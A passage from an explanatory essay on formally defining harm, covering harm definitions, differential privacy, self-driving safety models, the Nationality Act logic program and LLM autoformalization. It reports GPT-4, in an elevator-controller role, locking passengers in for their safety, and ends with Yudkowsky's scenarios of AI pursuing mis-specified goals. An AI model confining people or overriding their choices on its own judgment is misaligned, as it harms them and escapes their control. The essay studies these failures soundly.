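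Having more than two options causes trouble of its own. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine three treatments for latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a complete cure):

| Treatment | Results |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop highly resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) |
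| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) |

Suppose a hospital adopts a new treatment whenever it helps at least as many patients as it harms, compared with the current one. At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, so the hospital adopts strong antibiotics. At least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, so it switches to weak ones. But at least two thirds do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics, so by the hospital's own rule, its final treatment is worse than no treatment.

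The circle arises partly because this rule counts how many patients are worse off but ignores by how much. Richens and colleagues weigh harms by their size. If the default action also stays fixed, each treatment gets a single figure for expected harm, so the treatments can be ranked without a circle. The criticism applies to a hospital that changes its baseline every time it changes treatment, as hospitals tend to do when they compare each new drug with current practice.

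Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if it lowers average utility. This definition ranks treatments consistently and requires only data that a trial can provide, but it counts the two treatments in the earlier example as equally good, so it loses the distinction that Richens and colleagues set out to capture. The ranking also depends heavily on the utilities chosen. One plausible set of utilities for the six outcomes puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, while another set that orders the outcomes the same way reverses the ranking of the treatments.

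### Who supplies the inputs?

All three formal approaches need information that they do not generate:

| | Weld and Etzioni | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the world works | Every effect of every action | A causal model, including background factors | A causal model |
| What matters | A list of protected conditions | A utility function | An outcome variable and its utilities |
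| Compared with what | The state at the start | A default action | A default utility and a set of alternatives |
| Further choices | Which conditions may lapse for a while | Which causal paths to include | Which variables and values to include |

The two modern definitions improve on a list of harms. Both are explicit definitions, so within a given model a program can derive that an action is *not* harmful. They are also general enough to cover ways a machine might hurt people that nobody foresaw, provided that the causal model implies the effect and the utility function gives it a low value.

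But that proviso covers most of what the builders of Cyc were trying to write down. To predict that running a petrol generator indoors will hurt the people in the house, the model needs a variable for carbon monoxide. Deciding whether a missing tip harms a waiter requires knowing the country's customs, which are the kind of fact that Lenat's team typed in by hand. The definitions show where such facts belong but don't supply them.

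Even the choice of variables can decide a case. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It will hit the obstacle in eight seconds, and the manufacturer allows drivers ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. If the model contains only the fence and the collision as options, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because the collision would have been worse. Bob insists that he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes this third option, then under the same definition the car strictly harmed him.

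Richens and colleagues openly leave the choice of default action and paths to the practitioner, just as medical statisticians must choose what to compare a drug with. Beckers and colleagues regard the freedom to set the default as a feature, and expect reasonable people to disagree about it. This freedom is useful in a courtroom, where both sides can state exactly where they differ and a judge can choose. A household robot in a new situation has no judge, so it must either be given its defaults in advance or work them out itself.

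So these definitions mostly leave common sense to whoever supplies the inputs. Some of that work is easier in medicine, where trials can measure a drug's average effects, patients can say which outcomes they prefer, and current practice offers an obvious baseline. That is why the examples that work best are medical. Modellers in other fields have less to go on. Beckers and colleagues admit that checking their definition is intractable in general, but they expect this to cause few problems because practical models will have few variables. Somebody must then decide what to leave out, as the builders of microworlds did.

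The causal model could also come from the AI system itself, so that nobody would have to write it by hand. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines both kinds of harm relative to a system's internal model of the world. But if that model is wrong about what an action does, the action could count as harmless under these definitions and still injure someone.

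## Where have formal definitions of loose concepts held up?

Like harm, secrecy, privacy, careful driving and citizenship are loose concepts that people have tried to make exact. All four have formal definitions, and people now use those of secrecy and privacy to protect data on a very large scale. These four are a biased sample, since people tend to forget the definitions that failed, but they give some idea of what a definition of harm would need.

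### A message that stays secret

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with Ana's public key, but only Ana has the secret needed to decrypt it. By the early 1980s there was good reason to think that an eavesdropper could not recover a whole message. Goldwasser and Micali (1984) pointed out in *Probabilistic Encryption* that this protection is not enough. If two people play cards over the telephone and one player can work out the suit of the other's encrypted card, the game is ruined, even if he can't tell which card it is. A published scheme for such games did leak one bit of information about hidden cards.

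If a method always encrypts the same message in the same way, an eavesdropper who suspects that the message is "yes" can encrypt "yes" with Ana's public key and compare the result with the encrypted message they intercepted.

Goldwasser and Micali therefore proposed a stricter definition. Encryption is *semantically secure* if anything an eavesdropper can efficiently compute about the message from its encrypted form, they could also efficiently compute without it. If all the possible messages have the same length, this definition protects every fact about the message's content, such as the suit of a card or the length of a name, without having to list each one.

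To meet the definition, they made encryption random. Their method sends one bit at a time, and each bit has many possible encodings. A toy version works with remainders after division by 21:

- To send a 1, the sender squares a random number that shares no factor with 21. The remainder is 1, 4 or 16.
- To send a 0, she also multiplies the square by 5, which Ana has published. The remainder is 5, 20 or 17.

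Ana knows that 21 is 3 × 7, so she can decrypt by dividing by 3. The encodings of 1 leave a remainder of 1, and the encodings of 0 leave a remainder of 2. If 21 is replaced by a number with hundreds of digits, nobody knows an efficient way to tell the encodings of 1 from those of 0 on an ordinary computer without knowing the factors.

The proof of security assumes that no such way exists, which nobody has proved. The proof also covers only eavesdroppers with limited computing power, because anyone with unlimited computing power could find the factors. A large enough quantum computer could find them quickly, which would make the assumption false.

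Semantic security also leaves out much of what people want from a secure message. An eavesdropper can still see who is writing to whom, when, and how much. He can also tamper with the message. In the toy version, he can intercept a 4, multiply it by 5 and pass on 20, which turns Ana's 1 into a 0, although he can't decrypt either number. Cryptographers have separate definitions for security against tampering.

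One reason to trust the definition is that it turned out to be equivalent to a quite different one. Under the other definition, encryption is secure if an eavesdropper who picks two messages and receives one of them encrypted can do hardly better than guess which it was. When two formal definitions of a concept agree in every case, they probably don't depend much on the choice of wording. The two modern definitions of harm, by contrast, disagree about a simple choice between two drugs.

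### What one person's data can reveal

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a similar goal for databases: people with access to one should learn nothing about an individual that they couldn't learn without it. No useful database can meet a formal version of this goal. Dwork, in *Differential Privacy*, explains why with the height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter. Suppose somebody knows only that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If he then learns the average height of Lithuanian women from a database, he can work out Gross's exact height, whether or not her data are in the database.

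Encryption avoids this problem because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. A database has no such key, because its honest users and its attackers see the same answers.

Some exact definitions of privacy also failed to match the concept. *K-anonymity* requires every published record to match at least k − 1 others in details that could identify someone, such as age and postcode. But if five matching records all list HIV, anyone who knows that Ben is one of the five can tell that he has it. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues object in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2017, the journal version of a 2006 paper) that k-anonymity describes the form of the data and does not directly capture what privacy means.

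Their own definition, *differential privacy*, compares what happens with a person's data and without them. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if

```
Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]
```

for any two databases x and x′ that differ by one person's data, and any set S of possible outputs. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients with lung disease. It can meet the definition by adding a random error y to the count, with probability density proportional to e^(−ε|y|). With ε = 0.1, the average size of the error is 10, so a true count of 1,300 might appear as 1,309. Adding Alice's record changes the true count by at most 1, so the error needed to produce a given published figure also changes by at most 1, and ε|y| changes by at most 0.1. Any published figure is therefore at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, times as likely with her record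 as without it.

Suppose that without Alice's record there is a 10 per cent chance that the figure will lead an insurer to refuse her. With her record, the chance is at most 11.05 per cent. The same factor applies to the risk that she loses her job because of the figure, and to any other consequence of it. Nobody has to list these harms in advance, because her record can affect her only through the published figure. This limit on one source of harm is proven and doesn't require a definition of harm.

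The limit weakens for groups and for repeated questions. For a family of five, the factor is e^0.5, which allows a risk of 10 per cent to rise to 16.5 per cent. If the hospital publishes a hundred such counts, the values of ε add up to 10, and e^10 is about 22,000, so the guarantee gives almost no protection. The mathematics doesn't determine which ε is acceptable, and Dwork and colleagues describe ε as "a parameter chosen by policy". With ε = 1, the average error in a single count is only 1, but the insurer's 10 per cent could become 27 per cent.

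They also explain that the definition deliberately permits some inferences about individuals. If a study shows that smokers often get lung disease, anyone who knows that Alice smokes can conclude that she is at high risk. This is true whether or not the study used her data, so it does not breach her privacy in the technical sense. But if an insurer raises her premium on this basis, she may well feel that it has pried into her health.

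The law also covers matters that the definition leaves out. European data protection law, for example, requires an organisation to have a legal basis for collecting personal data and gives people a right to see what it holds about them. A hospital that had no right to collect Alice's record could still publish differentially private counts. Its staff could also read her record out of curiosity without violating the definition, because the standard set-up assumes that whoever holds the data is trustworthy.

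Despite these gaps, organisations use differential privacy. According to Dwork and colleagues, the first large public use was OnTheMap, a US Census Bureau tool that maps where people live and work, and software companies later used a version that adds noise before any data reach them. The Census Bureau also used differential privacy for the 2020 census.

### A safe following distance

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, wanted a proof of safety because testing alone would take too long. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, estimate that human drivers cause about one death per million hours of driving. Showing that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer would take roughly 30 billion miles of test driving, and the testing would have to start again after any change to the software.

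Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues formalised the legal *duty of care*, the duty to take reasonable care not to hurt others, in a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Under RSS, a car should never *cause* an accident. Nobody can prove that a car will never be in one, because on a busy motorway the surrounding cars can always hit it. They started from five common-sense rules, the first of which is "Do not hit someone from behind."

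Even this rule has exceptions. If the car in front rolls backwards down a hill into the car behind, the driver in front is to blame. They therefore wrote a separate definition for cars moving towards each other. For two cars moving in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is:

```
d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2·b) − w² / (2·c)
```

The rear car's speed is v and the front car's is w. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most c. The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance. If d is negative, the safe distance is zero.

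Take two cars travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with illustrative values of ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 5 and c = 8 metres per second squared:

```
30 + 1 + 102.4 − 56.25 ≈ 77 metres
```

If the gap falls below this distance, the situation is *dangerous*, and the rear car must brake as specified until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The proof that the rear car never hits the front car works by induction. No collision can happen while the gap is safe, and when the gap first becomes unsafe, the rear car still has just enough room to respond. Each dangerous period therefore ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next one.

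*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked version of the proof for motion along the road, using a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. It also translates the model into Python code while preserving the proof.

The proof depends on the four parameters. If the front car can actually brake at 10 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 88 metres, so a car following at 77 could hit it. Setting c to infinity removes this risk but raises the safe distance to 133 metres, as if every car ahead were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues admit that this would prevent normal traffic flow, and argue that regulators should set the values.

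As a result, much of the original question of how much care is reasonable depends on the values of a few numbers. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts. Later work cited in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) calibrates the model with recordings of real driving. Such recordings show how closely people follow one another, but not whether that distance is reasonable. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider. The standard does not require RSS or set values for its numbers.

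The proof also covers only the car's decisions. If a camera misses a lorry, the car may calculate a correct distance to the wrong vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat such errors separately, using redundant sensors and statistical tests.

### Who is a British citizen?

Secrecy, privacy and safe distances take only a few lines to define. British citizenship takes an Act of Parliament. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated most of the 1981 Act into rules that a computer could run. The first clause, on people born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect, looks roughly like this:

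```
BornInUK(x, d) ∧ AfterCommencement(d) ∧ Parent(z, x)
    ∧ (Citizen(z, d) ∨ Settled(z, d)) → Citizen(x, d)
```

Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the British Nationality Act's 73 pages into about 500 rules in two months, without legal help. She could start from a text that lawyers had already written, whereas Cyc's builders had to work out what everybody knows. She and her colleagues started with "citizen" and defined each term by simpler ones, such as "settled", until they reached terms the Act leaves undefined.

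Some of those undefined terms are vague, like "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English", and Sergot and colleagues did not try to define them. The program's answer could be that Peter is a citizen *if he is of good character*. They handled discretion similarly. Where the Act lets a minister relax a time limit, one rule covers the ordinary case and another applies only if the minister agrees.

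Exact language also caused trouble in "The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program". Under the Act, an abandoned newborn found in the United Kingdom is a citizen unless somebody shows the contrary. The program usually treated a statement as false if it could not prove it. If nobody knew who the parents were, it would fail to prove that either was a citizen or settled, conclude that neither was, and deny the child citizenship, the opposite of the intended result. The paper fixes this by requiring both parents to be identified before the program can draw that conclusion. It also notes that the Act had no provision for a child whose parents turn up later and do not qualify.

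A late clause could force changes throughout the rules. For example, the Act allows a child born outside marriage to become legitimate when the parents marry, which affects whether the man legally counts as the father. "Parent of x" therefore had to become "parent of x on date d" wherever it appeared. Sergot and colleagues wrote that it was largely a matter of luck whether such a change was easy. They also saw no rigorous way to justify the axioms.

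COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, objects in its legal critique *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022) that the program leaves its user to interpret vague terms, although only courts and tribunals can settle their meaning authoritatively. The program also left out case law. Its builders chose a new Act partly because it had no case law yet, but case law would build up as courts applied the Act.

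Of the four cases, this is the weakest evidence that people can rely on a formal definition, because the program was only an experiment. But it did start a line of research. Tiscornia (1995), in *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming Workshop at the ICLP 94 Conference*, counts it among the first and best-known projects of its kind and mentions others that followed, mostly in Europe.

Several governments, including New Zealand's, have since tried "rules as code", writing an official version of a law that computers can run. In 2021 French researchers introduced Catala, a programming language for legislation that uses a form of default logic to represent rules and their exceptions. While testing it on French family benefits, they found an error in the official software. Most such projects deal with taxes and benefits, where the law already prescribes a calculation.

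### What the successes share

The table compares the four cases on five features that might explain why they worked.

| | Secrecy | Privacy | Safe driving | Citizenship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few, measurable variables | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the sensors work | No |
| Fixed setting | The encryption method, with any message | The publishing procedure, with any data | Roads with known rules | The text of one Act |
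| Stated adversary or purpose | An eavesdropper with limited computing power | Anyone who sees the output | Avoiding blame for accidents | Deciding individual cases |
| Errs on the safe side | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the parameters are right | No |
| Who handles the rest | Designers of other protections | Policymakers and data protection authorities | Regulators and courts | Ministers and courts |

A formal definition can evidently hold up even with many variables, since formalizing the Nationality Act took hundreds of rules. That many rules could work because citizenship is a legal status that Parliament created by writing the Act. The program could misrepresent the Act, but there was no further fact about who is really a citizen for it to get wrong. The concept of harm doesn't come from a statute, so if a parliament passed a definition of it, people could still suffer in ways the definition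 omitted.

Semantic security and differential privacy depend least on the outside world, because each is a property of a procedure that people designed. The hospital generates its random errors itself, so it knows their probabilities exactly and needs no assumptions about insurers. RSS does need assumptions about other drivers' brakes, which are the part most likely to be false.

Erring on the side of caution is useful only if one kind of error is safer than the other. A hospital that is unsure whether a data table is private enough to release can withhold it with little harm. A self-driving car can leave a bigger gap when the safe distance is uncertain, but it can't stop in the middle of a motorway. Citizenship decisions have no safe side, because wrongly granting a passport and wrongly refusing one are both serious errors.

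All four definitions also leave out part of the original concept. Goldwasser and Micali did not try to protect against unlimited computing power, Dwork and colleagues did not try to prevent every disclosure, Mobileye did not try to prevent every accident, and Sergot and colleagues did not try to define good character. These definitions are explications in Carnap's sense, and they are useful partly because anyone can see exactly what they exclude.

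A definition of harm could have most of these features in a narrow domain, such as a hospital pump that gives morphine. The relevant quantity is the dose, which the pump can measure, and the purpose is to prevent an overdose. A doctor sets the limit for each patient, and a regulator investigates accidents. One could prove that the pump never exceeds the limit, and in unclear cases the pump can stop and alert a nurse. The patient could still come to harm, since the doctor may set the wrong limit, but a hospital could reasonably rely on this guarantee. Harm from an insulin pump is harder to define, because a patient can die from too little insulin as well as too much. The definition would also need a lower limit, and stopping the pump would no longer be safe.

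A general-purpose assistant would lack most of these features. It might help with both a tax return and chest pain, so no short list of measurements would cover its work. It often can't err on the safe side either, because refusing to answer a question about chest pain could lead to a death. Courts could still decide the cases that the definition leaves open, but usually only after someone had been hurt. Its designers also couldn't easily copy the hospital's protection of Alice, which works because her record can affect her only through one published figure. An assistant can affect people through everything it says, does or fails to do.

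## How far do language models remove the old obstacles?

Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually learn by reading. Large language models do learn from text, by training to predict the next word across hundreds of billions of words. Nobody had to type in that bread is not a drink or that people die without food, yet a current chatbot can answer Pratt's questions about both. Developers no longer have to enter most everyday facts by hand, as Cyc's builders did for decades.

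It is less clear how far language models remove the other obstacles. A safety proof needs rules that hold in unforeseen cases, a vocabulary that covers whatever turns out to be relevant, and an exact meaning for words like "harm".

### A test made of pronouns

In 2010 the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed a test that he thought only a program with common sense could pass. The program has to work out what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. A pair of sentences like this is called a *Winograd schema*, after a 1972 example by Terry Winograd that closely resembles Lenat's sentences about the police and the demonstrators.

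The design blocks some shortcuts. The examiners pick one sentence from each pair at random, so a program that always chooses the nearest noun gets about half the answers right, the same as guessing. Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve by word association. If a sentence says that a racecar passed a school bus because "it was going so fast", a program could decide that "it" means the racecar just because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

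At a public contest in 2016, no program did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) puts the first better result, 57.1 per cent, in 2018. In November 2019 a language model with extra training on similar problems reached 90.1 per cent.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), two of whom had helped develop the Winograd Schema Challenge, concluded in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that the test was easy for people to pass and easy to mark, but not an adequate test of common sense. They had assumed that because people work out what the pronoun refers to by thinking about sizes, a program would have to do the same. But a model might have learned to use the fact that large things don't fit into small ones only to resolve pronouns, and be unable to use it to help someone pack a suitcase.

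This objection predates the success, so it doesn't change the standard after the fact. In a 2011 email to Davis, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that the challenge would produce clever techniques for this one kind of sentence but no progress on understanding.

Kocijan and colleagues recommended tests that are harder to mark, such as free-form questions about a long document or a new task explained in words. They saw little evidence that language models could reason consistently well about everyday matters, but they were writing around the time ChatGPT appeared. Researchers now routinely give models the kinds of tasks Kocijan and colleagues recommended, including translating statutes into logic, so the earlier conclusion is a poor guide to current systems.

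### Joining a language model to Cyc

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) still saw a role for hand-written knowledge. They objected that language models produce text that is plausible but not necessarily correct. They listed 16 requirements for future AI and argued that any trustworthy general system would have to combine a language model with formal reasoning, mainly because a person can audit Cyc's reasoning step by step. In a combined system, the language model might extract from a patient's notes that her kidneys are failing, and Cyc might then infer that extra water could harm her.

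Few people outside Cycorp could try this. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which addresses the same list of requirements, notes that Cyc is proprietary and complex. An audit trail is also only as reliable as its premises, as the axiom about Lewis acids showed. More recent hybrids pair a language model with a general-purpose solver and a small set of rules for a single domain.

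### From a written policy to a solver

*Autoformalization* is machine translation of ordinary language into a formal language. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a version for company policies called Automated Reasoning checks. The customer uploads a document of rules, and a language model extracts a list of variables and some logical rules from it. Suppose a college handbook allows students to submit homework late exactly when they have a doctor's note:

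```
MaySubmitLate ↔ HasNote
```

The college's chatbot then tells Ana, who has a note, that she may submit late. A language model translates this exchange into values for the variables, with HasNote as a fact and MaySubmitLate as the claim. A solver looks for an assignment of true or false to each variable that fits the rule and the fact but not the claim. There isn't one, so the claim follows, and the result is VALID. If the chatbot had told Ben, who has no note, the same thing, no assignment would fit the rule, the fact and the claim together, and the result would be INVALID.

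The solver's step is as trustworthy as any other proof. The weak points are the translations of the handbook and the conversation, because a language model does both. The customer gets a report on how well the extracted rules match the handbook, and can test the rules with questions before using them.

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives a good example of what can go wrong. A student who writes that she can submit her homework late because she has a *fake* doctor's note may get the result VALID if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. The college can add one:

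```
MaySubmitLate ↔ HasNote ∧ NoteGenuine
```

But the note might be genuine and two years old, or it might be her brother's. This is the qualification problem again, though the interface is much better. If somebody asked a current chatbot whether a fake note counts, it would almost certainly answer that it does not. The language model's knowledge is lost here because the solver receives only the values of the listed variables.

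A language model can also help find exceptions before the rules go into use. A hospital that asks a current model when a glass of water might harm a patient will get a long list within seconds. This is faster than assembling a committee, and the list may include cases the committee would miss. But nobody can tell whether the model's list is complete either.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims that the checks deliver "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This is the vendor's own figure, and "up to" suggests a best case. It may also measure the wrong thing for safety. If it means the share of correct answers that the checks accept, a check that accepted everything would score 100 per cent. A hospital would want to know how many wrong answers the checks mark as VALID. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock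 Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) also acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

The checks report problems but do not block anything, so the customer's software has to decide what to do with an invalid answer. *VERAFI* (2025), a system for financial questions, instead puts autoformalized rules into the language model's instructions to guide its reasoning. This may improve the answers, but a model can fail to follow its instructions, so it doesn't guarantee that any answer follows the rules.

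### Which facts get a symbol?

Fodor asked how a program could tell which facts are relevant. In conversation, language models do this surprisingly well without anyone listing the facts. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) reports a dialogue in which GPT-4 played an elevator controller that had to obey Asimov's laws. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. An earlier passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and an order for everybody to stay where they were. A couple who seemed not to know about this then got in and asked for the lobby.

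GPT-4 connected the virus, the order and the couple's ignorance without a frame axiom that required it to. It then locked them in the elevator for their own safety. When told later that some time had passed, it let them out because keeping them there might do more harm than good. A single dialogue with a model that is now old is weak evidence of how often such things happen, but it shows that a program can pick out the relevant facts and still weigh them in a way most people would reject.

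The problem of relevance returns when somebody wants a formula, because a formula can mention only what its vocabulary has symbols for, and somebody has to choose those symbols first. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates written requirements into a logic for sequences of events, which can express, for example, that a car stays still until the light is green. When the system was tried on driving law, the main limitation was gaps in the vocabulary. If there is no symbol for the flashing lights on a school bus, the program cannot write a rule about them, however well it interprets the statute.

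Choosing fluents is still partly manual. In a study of Texas statutes, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett drafted a vocabulary by hand, used a language model to extend it, and then corrected the result themselves. This is the same kind of work as building Cyc's ontology, though much less of it.

### Well formed but wrong

Suppose a traffic rule forbids parking within 15 feet of a fire hydrant, and a language model produces one of these formulas, with the distance in feet:

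```
Parked(x) → Distance(x, hydrant) ≥ 15
Parked(x) → Distance(x, hydrant) ≤ 15
```

Any syntax checker will accept both, but the second one requires people to park next to the hydrant. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that checking syntax helps with every family of models, but that checking meaning is a different and harder problem. A proof checker can confirm with certainty that a proof is valid, but *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) points out that no automatic system can confirm a translation with anything like that certainty.

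It is still possible to check for signs of translation errors. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translated each rule into logic, translated the formula back into English, and then translated that English into logic again. A solver compared the two formulas by searching for a situation in which one is true and the other false. If it found one, at least one of the three translations was wrong. A language model then had to identify the first faulty step, and the program redid the translations from that step.

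The method was tested on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. To check whether the solver's comparison reflected meaning, a separate model judged whether each original rule and its English back-translation implied each other. Rules that failed the solver's test had drifted from the original meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed. When Claude diagnosed the errors, repairing only the faulty step worked best, but this advantage disappeared when GPT-5.2 diagnosed them.

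Passing the test is therefore some evidence of a faithful translation, but Amrollahi and colleagues stress that it is not a guarantee. Suppose a rule requires drivers to go slowly near a school, and the first translation turns "slowly" into "at under 20 miles per hour". The English version and the second formula will both include that limit, so the two formulas will agree even though neither means what the legislature wrote.

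Many systems use another language model to judge whether a translation preserves the original meaning. The method in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), for example, turns written instructions for an AI agent into rules about what the agent may do. A conventional program checks them for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never apply, while a language model compares their meaning with the instructions. The language model's check is the weaker one. In experiments on mathematical statements, *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) found that simple mechanical tests caught translation errors that every language-model judge had missed.

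One of these tests puts numbers into the formal statement and checks whether the results are as expected. Another looks for vacuous statements, which are true only because nothing meets their conditions. For example, "every married bachelor is harmless" is true because there are no married bachelors. Neither test catches every error, and the formal statement still often covers less than the original. A hospital could get a valid proof that a robot never injures an adult, even though its policy was about all patients.

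Measured error rates can be low if the original sentence is clear. NeuroSTAR got 96.4 per cent right on one strict set of sentences and 100 per cent on another, but its developers had first removed 48.43 per cent of the existing test data after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies in it. The results suggest that translation is nearly a solved problem for clear sentences, which are still hard to find. Even 96.4 per cent may be too low for a proof. At that rate, about 18 rules would be wrong in a set of 500, the size of the British Nationality Act program.

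People could read the formulas themselves, but they need help with this too. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) studied the rules that determine who can open which files on a cloud service. Language models explained these rules fluently but not precisely enough to rely on. The paper's tool therefore computes exactly which requests a policy allows and uses a language model only to simplify the description. When people used the tool to review policy changes, their accuracy on the hardest part of the task rose from 39 to 93 per cent.

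### Proofs by the hundred

Writing the proofs may soon be the easy part. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that a result took, on average, roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, that some manuscripts have no Lean version, and that nobody had independently verified the claims.

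In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating any claim that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model. His doubt is about how the model found the proofs. Anyone can check a published proof by running Lean on it, regardless of who or what wrote it.

A reader who trusts Lean can skip the proof but still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. Mathematicians have usually agreed on the statement of a famous conjecture for decades, but a company that wants a proof of harmlessness has no agreed statement to start from.

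A powerful prover makes a bad statement more dangerous in one respect, because it is more likely to find a proof that exploits a mistake in the axioms. Researchers can also use this ability to find mistakes, by having the prover try to derive absurd conclusions, such as that running a petrol generator indoors is harmless. If it succeeds, at least one axiom is false. If the chemists had supplied a list of absurdities, this test might have exposed many of the mistakes in SRI's chemistry axioms with almost no effort.

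### Fifty-six rules and five readers

Policies are hard to translate into formulas partly because the original rules have no single meaning, and some are vague on purpose. *interwhen* (2026), which has language models write programs that check whether an AI agent complies with a policy, gives the examples "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction". Any formula for the first needs a time limit in seconds, which the policy doesn't give.

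He et al. tested this on rules that companies use to train AI systems. They asked five openly available language models whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules from the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for two rules, in more than 85 per cent. One of those two required a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to apply to routine requests such as a question about a spreadsheet.

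These numbers probably exaggerate the ambiguity. A single dissenter out of five counts as disagreement, and a model may dissent because it has misread the conversation. But the readings do vary. A model told to minimise harm, He and colleagues observe, might count only physical harm, or might include emotional harm and reputational damage, and might switch between the two unpredictably.

They tried two remedies from the law. The first was to make all five models follow the same rule of interpretation, as courts often do when they read a statute narrowly or in the light of its purpose. The models usually disagreed less when they did this. The second was to rewrite the rules, as a legislature might amend a law. One model read each rule in 12 different ways, and another revised the wording until the readings mostly agreed. One rule's average disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027, on a scale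 where 0 means complete agreement.

The rule's new wording explains the improvement. The original required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the revision required only that it not "promote or condone" them. Nearly all ordinary replies, such as a soup recipe, neither promote nor oppose torture, so it was unclear whether they satisfied the original rule. The revised rule is clearer because it demands less. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, and the revision is probably an improvement for a chatbot.

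But He and colleagues warn that agreement between readers does not guarantee that the rule means what its author intended. Defining harm as bodily injury would also bring near-perfect agreement, but it would leave out theft. The rewriting method rewards agreement and penalises large changes to the text, but even a small change can remove much of its meaning.

### Understanding values and having them

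If language models understand what people care about, perhaps nobody needs to define harm. Researchers disagree about how much that understanding helps, and part of the disagreement is about what an older argument claimed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the older argument in "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007). He imagined a machine that makes a specified outcome happen. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. He could add that she must be alive, but she might then survive with terrible injuries. Yudkowsky concluded that no short wish is safe, because what the man wants depends on nearly everything he values.

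In "Magical Categories" (2008), Yudkowsky argued that training on examples does not avoid the problem. He was responding to a proposal to teach a superintelligent AI to value human happiness by showing it smiling faces. Tiny molecular pictures of smiles, he replied, might fit the learned category just as well. The examples would not rule them out, since nobody would think to include them as counterexamples, and a powerful AI could fill the solar system with them.

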